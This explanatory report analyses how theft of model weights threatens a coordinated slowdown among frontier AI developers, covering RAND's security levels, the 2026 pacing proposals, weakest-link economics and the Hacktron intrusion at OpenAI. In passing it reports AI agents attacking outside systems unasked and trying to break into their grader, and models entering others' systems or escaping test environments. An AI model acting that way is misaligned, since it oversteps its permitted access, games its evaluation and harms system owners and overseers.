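# Weakest-link security when several AI developers slow down together

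## Why does theft matter to a joint AI slowdown?

In a coordinated slowdown, several AI developers deliberately advance their models' capabilities more slowly than they could. These are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. The usual reason for slowing down is to give safety work time to keep up with the models, though some supporters also hope to use the time to improve security. Such proposals go back at least to 2023. In 2026 they gained the backing of senior people in the industry, who mostly use the term "pacing".

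The developers that slow down together form a coalition. Outsiders will include rival companies at home or abroad, criminal groups that want to use an advanced model without building one, and perhaps governments with their own programmes. Members give up progress they could have made, and they are unlikely to keep doing so unless outsiders stay behind. An outsider can catch up by developing its own model, which takes chips, staff and time, and members can roughly foresee this. It can also steal a member's model. Theft may be quick, the owner may not notice it, and it gives the outsider the capabilities that the coalition had decided to approach slowly. Each member therefore has a stake in how well the others protect their models.

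### What a thief would take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training starts from numbers that produce nonsense and adjusts them, on thousands of chips, until the model performs well. The resulting files can be terabytes in size, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused a study of AI security on weights because they combine all the expensive inputs to a model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, models that the industry has long since surpassed. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, and a thief pays only this running cost. The thief also needs chips and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training. RAND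 considered the architecture easier to get than the weights because it is far smaller, many more employees have to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and an expert might work it out from the weights themselves.

Theft also ends the owner's control over how a model is used. A developer that serves a model over the internet can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and nobody can recall the copy. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The incidents involved a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

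Thieves can also steal algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that let a developer train better models or train them at lower cost. The thief would still need chips, data and time to train a model, but the secrets would speed up the development of every model the thief trained afterwards. Algorithmic secrets are probably also harder to guard than weights, for the same reasons RAND gave for architecture, which takes up little space and which many people need for their daily work. RAND's study did not cover the confidentiality of architecture, source code or training data, so its scale of security levels concerns the theft of weights.

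Theft threatens the coalition's lead, which is the time an outsider would need, without theft, to reach the coalition's present capability. Suppose that an outsider is ten months behind and steals the weights of the coalition's best model. It closes the gap in capability as soon as it runs the copy, but it still has fewer chips, so it can run fewer copies than the model's owner can and will train a successor more slowly. It also lacks the people who built the model and know how to improve it. How much these disadvantages matter depends on what the thief wants. Someone planning a cyberattack may need only a few copies for a few weeks, while a company that hopes to overtake the coalition needs the chips and the staff as well.

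The same theft does more damage during a slowdown. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the coalition moves at half its former speed while the outsider keeps advancing at the coalition's former full speed. Without theft, the coalition's ten-month lead shrinks by half a month every month and runs out after twenty months, so the members know roughly how long they have. If the outsider steals the best model at the end of the fourth month, it wipes out the remaining eight months of lead, and the members lose the sixteen more months of slower work they had counted on.

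A stolen model also keeps its value longer when the coalition slows down. A thief who cannot improve the model is ten months behind again after ten months if the coalition works at full speed, and after twenty months if it works at half speed. These figures simplify by assuming steady progress on both sides, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact numbers.

### RAND's five security levels

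Work on this subject mostly rates how well a developer protects its weights on a scale from the same 2024 study. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from attacks on out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which would be feasible for each of five classes of attacker. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one class. A system is at SL3, for instance, if it can probably stop the third class of attacker and the two below it. RAND also listed the measures it considered the minimum for reaching each level.

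| Level | Attackers that the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
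| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL3 adds insiders to the threats a system must withstand. RAND leaves them out of its SL2 threat model, even though it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. The leading states can run SL4 operations more than a hundred times a year, whereas SL5 covers operations against the few targets that matter most to them. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop its attackers, but one could only plausibly claim this about a system at SL5.

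Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. A developer may have excellent software security and still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a less protected machine. RAND's experts largely agreed about the measures for the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper half of the scale is therefore much less certain than the numbering makes it look.

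RAND offered the levels as a rough guide, not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and did not specify which level any particular model requires. It judged SL5 out of reach at the time and expected that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to attain it. That judgment was based on the technology of mid-2024, when even the computing hardware that SL4 relies on to protect weights in use was not ready for production. The study introduced the scale, but its judgments about feasibility are little evidence of how secure any developer is in 2026.

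### The pacing proposals of 2026

The first of the year's main documents was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on the automation of AI research that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to such automation, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they said that the tools for doing so across the whole frontier did not exist.

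The list of signatories is the best evidence of support across the laboratories. It includes Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google. They signed as individuals, and their signatures do not commit their employers to anything. Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that the laboratories would voluntarily start designing coordination mechanisms before the government became involved.

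Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, and in September he went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must now slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the program that graded them. The incident did minimal economic damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over computers across the entire internet.

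The first of these reasons also makes theft more serious. If a model can do part of the research that leads to the next model, a thief who steals it gets some of the skilled labour that the outsider in the example lacked, though only as much as the thief's chips can run.

Pacing, in Amodei's sense, does not mean halting the training of models. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated strategy could provide the time without costing the developers their commercial advantage or the United States its lead. The second half of that claim needs good security, because a theft could end the lead overnight. His plan had three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

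1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

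Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which concerned access for outsiders, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The second and third steps were proposals to other parties. Anthropic did not commit to a unilateral slowdown, in which one developer slows down while the others do not.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The grand name is a matter of vocabulary: "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories besides Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). They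 agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees to it that the company fixes any problems.
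3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The passage about hacking follows several recent incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

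The Accord, as reported, covers the conduct of models but not their theft. The fullest account of the text is a news agency report, Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The terms it gives do not mention protecting weights or algorithmic secrets, or limiting the pace of development. They list cybersecurity, along with biosecurity and chemical threats, as an area in which companies should watch what their own models can do. A company could count the protection of its weights among its internal controls, which the auditor would then examine, but nothing in the reported terms requires this. The text also includes a promise to meet regularly and draw up updated safety standards and best practices, which is the most likely route to a common rule on security.

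The commitments are also voluntary. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it to journalists as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Basu summarizes the terms as letting the companies press ahead and police themselves, which is far from a coordinated slowdown.

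In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without restraint), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The protection of model weights does not appear in any of the five headings. Amodei again rejected a stop or a pause, arguing in part that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. That argument makes theft by a state central to the case for pacing, since a state that stole the leading model would not need to build it first.

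None of the 2026 documents described here binds two or more developers to slow down, and the speed limits and the pacing of the whole frontier were still proposals in November. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken other voluntary steps towards the framework, which it hopes to formalise over time. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

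## When does the least secure developer set the risk for everyone?

Under the weakest-link view of security, the worst-protected member of a coalition of AI developers largely determines how likely all the members are to lose their common lead. Whether this is true depends mainly on how thieves choose their targets and how good a model they would get.

### The chance of at least one theft

Take a coalition of five developers, with illustrative numbers. In a given year, thieves have a 5% chance of stealing a model from each of four members and a 40% chance of stealing one from the fifth. Suppose also that the thefts are independent, so that success or failure against one developer does not change the odds against another. The chance that every member escapes is then the product of their separate chances of escaping. If pᵢ is the chance of a theft at developer i, the chance of at least one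 theft in the whole coalition is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ stands for multiplying the terms for all the developers together. All five escape with a chance of 0.95⁴ × 0.60, or 49%, so the risk of at least one theft is 51%.

Bringing the weak developer down to 5% cuts this risk to 23%. If the four strong developers each get down to 1% instead, a cut of four-fifths, the risk is still 42%. Even if nothing could be stolen from those four, the fifth developer would leave the coalition with a 40% risk.

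The more secure developers also add to the total risk. If the fifth developer were perfectly secure, the other four would still create a 19% risk between them, and ten developers at 5% each would together create a 40% risk, the same as the weak developer alone. A large coalition of fairly secure companies can therefore be as exposed as a small one with an insecure member.

The result changes for a thief who makes only one attempt and knows which developer is easiest to rob. If the same percentages now represent the chance that an attempt succeeds, the thief targets the weak developer and succeeds 40% of the time. The other four percentages have no effect.

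| Security of the five developers (illustrative) | Independent thefts | One attempt on the easiest target |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 5%, one at 40% | 51% | 40% |
| All five at 5% | 23% | 5% |
| Four at 1%, one at 40% | 42% | 40% |

This is a pure weakest-link case. Once the fifth developer has reached 5%, improving further on its own doesn't help the coalition, because the thief will try another developer. All five have to improve to bring the thief's chance of success below 5%. A pure case also requires a thief who knows which developer is least secure. A thief who picked at random would succeed 12% of the time at the original figures.

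Real attackers probably fall between these cases. A criminal group that wants any powerful model is likely to look for the easiest one to take. An intelligence agency of a leading state has the resources to try them all, so the formula for independent thefts describes it better. Nobody can estimate the probabilities from past thefts, because there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The incidents that RAND counted were leaks. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for comparing ways to spend a security budget than for forecasting.

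### How much a thief would gain

So far every theft has counted the same, but a thief gains more by stealing a better model. The gain can be measured in months of progress. An outsider ten months behind the frontier gains four months by stealing from a developer that is six months behind, and nine months by stealing from one that is a month behind. It gains nothing from a developer that is further behind than itself. The gains from two thefts do not add up, because the outsider's position depends on the best model it has stolen.

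The thief's expected gain is the gain from a successful theft multiplied by the chance of success. Suppose the thief is ten months behind the frontier, the weak developer is six months behind, and one of the strong developers is at the frontier. An attempt on the weak developer is worth 0.40 × 4, or 1.6 months, and an attempt on the leader is worth 0.05 × 10, or half a month. The weak developer remains the better target until it falls almost nine months behind the frontier. An outsider only three months behind the frontier has no reason to steal from the same weak developer, even though its security is terrible, because the outsider is already ahead of it. The weakest link in a coalition therefore depends partly on who is trying to break it.

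Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are only months behind proprietary ones. Anyone can download them, so even an outsider that has built nothing can start from the best one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap is wider for hacking ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores proprietary models had reached six to seven months before.

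By these figures, a thief who wants general ability has little to gain from a developer more than about three months behind, since a model that is free to download would do as well, but one who wants to break into computers could still gain by stealing from a developer five months behind. The figures compare models' test scores, however, and a thief who took a stronger, unreleased model would gain more.

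The leading companies are even closer to one another. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under a month of progress. When companies are this close, a thief gains nearly as much from one as from another, so the choice of target depends on which is easiest to rob. The saying about the chain therefore fits this leading group much better than the industry as a whole.

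A slowdown could enlarge the group. Suppose the leaders slow down while the weak developer keeps its old pace, until it is one month behind them instead of six. Its security has not changed, but ignoring the outsider's own progress in the meantime, an attempt on it is now worth 0.40 × 9, or 3.6 months, more than twice as much as before. Weak security among laggards therefore poses a greater risk in any slowdown that lets them catch up.

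Whether laggards catch up depends on how the members write the rule. A limit that binds only the most capable models lets other developers catch up, while one that slows everyone in the same proportion keeps the capability gaps as they were. Amodei's second step, which includes limits on the rate of unchecked progress, could work either way. If the coalition limits only the most capable models, it has good reason to ask laggards for better security before they reach the frontier.

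### Why the weakest member may stay weak

Even when one developer's weak security exposes all the others, the problem may go unfixed. Economists have studied the obstacles as a problem of public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for them. A coalition's lead is a public good for its members because they all keep it if no thief gets through.

Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways individual contributions can combine. In the standard case they add up. In the weakest-link case the group gets only the smallest contribution, X = min xᵢ, and in the best-shot case it gets only the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with a city whose safety may depend on the total work that goes into a wall, the wall's height at its lowest point, or the height of the highest of several walls. For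 AI developers, protection against a thief who seeks the easiest target is a weakest-link good. A safety discovery that one laboratory makes and shares with the rest is closer to a best-shot good.

In Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, each of two members matches the other's contribution only up to its own limit, so they settle at the lower limit. The efficient level lies somewhere between the limits, but the reluctant member would lose by moving there. Persuasion alone is therefore unlikely to work, and the keener member might do better to help pay for the increase.

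Hirshleifer also described intermediate cases, in which the smallest contribution affects the outcome most and larger ones affect it progressively less. The five developers with independent thefts roughly fit this description. Cutting the weak developer's risk by one percentage point lowers the coalition's total risk by about 0.8 points, while the same cut at a strong developer lowers it by about 0.5. The weak developer probably also has cheaper improvements available, which is another reason to start there.

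In Varian's model, member i receives a value vᵢ if the system works, bears a cost cᵢ for each unit of effort, and stops adding effort when another unit would cost more than it is worth. If reliability depends only on the lowest effort, the member with the lowest ratio of value to cost (vᵢ/cᵢ) sets it for everyone. If it depends on the sum of efforts, the member with the highest ratio does all the work and the rest free-ride, benefiting without contributing.

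Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a theft is e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort among five developers, and that each developer values avoiding a theft at 10. Each unit of effort costs four of them 1 and the fifth 3, perhaps because its older computer system is harder to secure. A small increase in x is worth 10e^(−x) per unit to each developer, so the fifth stops when this falls to 3, which leaves a 30% chance of theft. The other four would continue until the chance was 10%, but exceeding the fifth's effort doesn't reduce the risk. The best level for the five together is where their combined benefit per unit, 50e^(−x), equals their combined cost per unit, 7. The chance of theft would then be 14%, less than half the 30% that results when each developer chooses its own effort.

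The harm in this example arises only because the members differ. Varian shows that when all members of a weakest-link group have the same costs and benefits, the best outcome they can reach by acting selfishly is also the best for the group, whatever its size. When costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive, so reliability falls. The problem is therefore smaller for a coalition of similar companies than for one that combines large companies with start-ups. A laggard may also be reluctant to invest in security because it earns less from the coalition's lead and so has less to protect.

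Even willing members can get stuck at a low level of effort. If each expects the others to do nothing, its best choice is to do nothing too. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. In Varian's model, any common level of effort from zero up to the most reluctant member's limit is a Nash equilibrium. Members avoid getting stuck if they act in turn and can see what the others have done, because the first mover knows that the second will match its effort.

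Experiments support this more hopeful side of the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in sequence and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicts. But developers can reproduce this result only if they can observe one another's security, much of which is hidden. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg find that a weakest-link group again has several equilibria when members know only their own costs, and that even the best of these is inefficient.

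Varian recommends a negligence rule rather than strict liability. Under strict liability, a member that causes a loss must compensate the others, however careful it was. A member that expects full compensation has no reason to make an effort itself, and in a weakest-link group one such member lowers security for the whole group. A negligence rule sets a standard of due care and makes only those who fall short of it pay. The standard also gives members one level of effort to aim for among the many stable ones. This is a theoretical argument for a common security baseline, and it depends on a court being able to tell afterwards how much care each developer took.

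### When one developer's choice depends on another's

In the weakest-link case, a member's extra effort is useless unless the others match it. More often, a developer's security protects it from one danger but leaves it exposed to another. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied this problem using airlines as the example. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from another airline that screens nothing. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to the aircraft in London, and nobody inspected the bag at either transfer.

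The model carries over to two AI developers that must each decide whether to invest in strong security. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that a developer that neglects security loses its own model.
- q is the chance that neglect at the other developer causes it a loss.
- L is the size of the loss, which is the same whether one theft occurs or two.
- c is the cost of strong security, which removes the first danger completely but does nothing about the second.

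With the illustrative values p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 100 and c = 19, each developer faces these expected costs:

| | The other invests | The other neglects |
|---|---|---|
| It invests | c = 19 | c + qL = 29 |
| It neglects | pL = 20 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 28 |

If the other developer invests, investing is worthwhile when c < pL, which holds because 19 is less than 20. If the other developer neglects security, investing is worthwhile when c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L. This threshold is only 18, so investing is not worthwhile at a cost of 19. The threshold falls because a developer that protects itself may suffer the loss anyway and will then have spent the money for nothing.

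Mutual investment and mutual neglect are therefore both stable, although each developer would save 9 by moving from the second to the first. All that either needs is confidence that the other will invest too. At other costs the problem is different:

| Cost of strong security | What the two developers do |
|---|---|
| Below 18 | Both invest, whatever each expects of the other |
| Between 18 and 20 | Both invest or both neglect, depending on what they expect |
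| Between 20 and 28 | Both neglect, although both would be better off if both invested |
| Above 28 | Both neglect, and mutual investment would leave them worse off |

When investing in security costs between 20 and 28, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to neglect security even if certain the other will invest, so reassurance is useless and the costs have to change. Kunreuther and Heal calculate the fine needed. At a cost of 24, for example, a fine of just over 6 for neglect would make investing the better choice whatever the other developer does. A subsidy of the same size for investing would have the same effect.

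The prisoner's dilemma covers a much wider range than the one in which reassurance is enough, and the difference is greater for rare events. The reassurance range has width pqL. If p and q are both 5% and L is again 100, it runs only from 4.75 to 5, while the prisoner's dilemma extends from 5 to 9.75. For two developers that face a low risk of theft, ordinary free riding is therefore a more plausible cause of neglect than the fear that the other will be robbed anyway.

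That fear can matter more in a larger group, depending on how the harm spreads. A bomb can destroy only one aircraft, so extra careless airlines add little to the danger for any one airline. With the original p, q and L, a careful airline's threshold stays at about 18 however many careless airlines there are. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, so the threshold for a network of n members is p(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹L, which falls to about 13 for five members and below 3 for twenty. Model theft resembles the virus, because one stolen frontier model can end the entire coalition's lead. Each developer's reason to invest could therefore shrink as the number of careless members grows.

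A careless member can also give thieves a way into the others. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how Chinese attackers stole plans for a fighter jet from a project involving many companies. They broke into some of the less secure companies and used that access to get into others. In such cases, a weak company raises the chance of a theft at a strong one, so the thefts can no longer be assumed to be independent.

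The coalition may not need to persuade every member. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) defines a "minimum critical coalition" as the smallest group whose investment tips everyone else from neglect to investment, and shows that this is also the cheapest group with that effect. The earlier *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the theory to members with different costs and risks, which suits AI developers better than the identical players of the two-company example. But tipping works only on a developer that would invest if the others did. A developer whose costs exceed pL would not invest even then, and if that developer is the weakest, the coalition is still exposed.

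Sometimes one member's security increases the risk to the others. Kunreuther and Heal consider a burglar who will rob one of several identical houses. If one householder installs a visible alarm, the burglar robs a different house. Similarly, if a thief picks at random among five AI developers, each has a 20% chance of being the victim. Once one of them has visibly protected itself, the other four face a 25% chance each. The protected developer benefits, but the coalition is no safer because the thief still robs one member. The higher risk gives the other four a stronger reason to invest in security, so all five may eventually be protected.

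Hidden security reverses the incentives. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on Lojack, a concealed device for tracing stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it deters theft in general, but the owners who pay for it receive less than a tenth of the total benefit. A developer that conceals the strength of its defences may likewise deter attacks on rivals that do not pay for the protection.

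### Where the comparison breaks down

Kunreuther and Heal's basic model takes the chances p and q as fixed, which makes sense for fires and ordinary accidents. But a determined thief adapts to the defender's actions. If one method fails, the thief tries another, and they may prefer a well-defended leader to a poorly defended laggard because only the leader has what they want.

Varian sketches such a contest between one attacker and one defender. When the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. When they are higher, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker still keeps trying. A company could easily be in the second position if the attacker is a state that treats the company's model as a top-priority target.

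Raising the weakest member's security to the level of the others may achieve little against such an attacker. Suppose, again for illustration, that an elite operation has a 60% chance of success against each of four developers and a 90% chance against the fifth, and that the state tries all five. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 99.7%. Reducing the chance of success against the fifth developer to 60% lowers that figure only to 99.0%. The coalition would have to strengthen every member a great deal to lower it much further, and RAND's experts disagreed on whether that was possible.

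There may also be several attackers, and only one has to succeed. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses a weakest-link group of defenders against a best-shot group of attackers. When all the attackers value success equally, only one is active in the equilibrium the paper singles out. When they value it differently, those who value it most may leave the attack to one who values it less. A coalition that watches only the outsider with the most to gain could therefore miss the actual attacker. The result assumes that all the attackers benefit when one succeeds, which would be true if the thief published the weights but much less so if it kept them.

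Thefts may also be correlated, for instance because several developers use the same supplier. If any attack good enough to rob a strong developer in the original five also works on all the rest, the chance of at least one theft falls from 51% to 40%, because the strong members no longer add separate risks. But the chance that all five lose their models in the same year rises from about 2.5 in a million to 5%. This can be worse for the coalition's lead, because a thief that robs everyone is certain to get the best model. In practice, a shared weakness is also likely to raise each developer's chance of theft, so the fall to 40% doesn't make one desirable.

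The most serious omission in the two-developer game is the harm to other people. L covers only a developer's own loss from a theft, and others may lose far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that push companies to deploy their models safely. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase years of a country's technological advantage and worsen races between developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar mismatch in how fast laboratories choose to develop AI, because each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. That model covers racing rather than theft, but a developer that saves money on security similarly keeps the savings while bearing only part of the added risk.

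Agreement among the developers does not remove this mismatch. Suppose a theft has a 20% chance of happening and would cost a developer 100 and the public another 900. Preventing it is worth 200 to society as a whole but only 20 to the developer. In the earlier example, perfect coordination between two developers raised the most each would willingly pay from 20 to 28.

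## How secure are the leading developers, and how unequal are they?

A coalition must find out which member has the weakest security before it can spend its security budget where it does the most good. Developers publish promises about security and sometimes describe their existing protections. Evidence from outside the companies is rarer and usually comes from break-ins, leaks and court cases.

### What the developers promise

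Several frontier developers publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the protection they intend to have in place once a model reaches them. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of AI companies' safety practices, compared the security plans of three developers as they stood in 2025. The comparison left out Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (called xAI in the White House Accord) and smaller developers such as Mistral.

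| Developer | Security standard | Attackers it covers | When the developer may do less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, which Anthropic says it has implemented, with a stricter ASL-4 to follow | ASL-3 covers most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, or insiders who can request access to systems that process weights | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
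| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, rising with capability | Those on RAND's scale | Other developers do not adopt similar protection |
| OpenAI | "High", with a stricter "Critical" standard to follow | Not stated | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |

Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3. It is a level on Anthropic's own AI Safety Level scale, and its security standard excludes many insiders from the threats it covers, while SL3 includes them. AI Lab Watch argues that this exception also applies to outsiders, because someone who hacks an employee's account gets that employee's access. It also guesses that Anthropic added the exception at the last minute because the company could not meet its earlier standard.

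Google DeepMind is the easiest developer to place on RAND's scale of security levels (SLs) because it uses that scale itself. It recommends about SL4 once humans are basically out of the loop in AI research, and about SL3 for models slightly below that, but gives no details of how it would reach either level. OpenAI's "High" standard is the hardest to place, though AI Lab Watch thought its themes sounded like SL2 or slightly better.

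These are one critic's judgments of the wording. AI Lab Watch did not test anyone's systems, and when ratings are based on documents, a developer can score worse for being candid. Critics can fault Anthropic on specifics because it names the attackers it does not expect to stop. OpenAI names none, so nobody can tell whether it has fallen short.

In all three frameworks, the strictest protection comes late. One of OpenAI's triggers for the "Critical" standard is a model that delivers a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. AI Lab Watch thinks a developer would need at least a couple of years to reach SL5 without prohibitive expense. A developer that started working towards SL5 only when it reached such a threshold would therefore keep its most valuable models behind weaker defences for about two years. OpenAI's threshold may be close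 if *Pacing the Frontier* is right about the automation of AI research.

The exceptions in the last column matter most to a coalition. Each company reserves the right to protect its models less if a competitor does so, so one careless developer could weaken the others' security as well as its own. OpenAI sets the strictest conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm what the competitor had done, judge that changing its own protections did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic says it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. An agreement among the developers could remove this reason for weakening protections, but only if each believed that the others were complying.

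Companies' descriptions of their current security are a little more informative than promises. For example, Anthropic says it has implemented ASL-3. In 2025, the trade publication SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI said it was working with the start-up SpecterOps, which runs continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's systems. This is good practice, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how often the attacks succeed.

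### The Hacktron intrusion at OpenAI

In July 2026, three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron broke into several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's internal code, in a test that OpenAI had not arranged. *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026) describes how they did it. They took control of OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's software, through a fault in one of its components. A separate flaw in OpenAI's own login system then let them take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. Employees can connect these accounts to other services, including the repository where the company's programmers store and edit code.

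The researchers wanted to prove they had access without learning anything sensitive, so they submitted a harmless proposed change to the code. They reported the first flaw on the morning of 25 July and stopped testing that afternoon. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and later paid them $6,500. It said its bounty programme explicitly excluded tests of the forum, so the payment was only for the flaw on its own side.

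Hacktron claims to have reached accounts and code, but not model weights. It says the accounts could in theory have given access to employees' emails and internal messages. Because the researchers stopped when they did, their test does not show whether a thief could have gone on to reach the weights. Access to the code was serious in itself, and *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report in which unnamed sources said the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets".

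The attackers got from their first discovery to the repository in less than 72 hours, although Hacktron had been studying frontier AI companies for a few months. Their means were modest, and in RAND's terms they seem closer to professional hackers making a moderate effort than to a state intelligence agency. This suggests that OpenAI's code was poorly protected in July 2026, but it doesn't show which RAND security level the company meets, because those levels concern the protection of model weights.

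Better AI also helped the researchers. According to Deutscher, they developed the first version of the attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It worked on their own copy of the forum software but failed against OpenAI's forum, which had an additional protection. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly found a way around that protection. Defences that pass a test may therefore fail a month later. A coordinated slowdown would help defenders somewhat if attackers rely on the participating developers' models, but less if attackers can use comparable models from other developers.

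The intrusion is weak evidence of how OpenAI compares with its rivals, because Hacktron did not put every developer through the same test. Jaiswal and colleagues later traced the faulty component to other large users, including Meta. OpenAI also pays outsiders to report flaws, which exposes some that might otherwise stay hidden.

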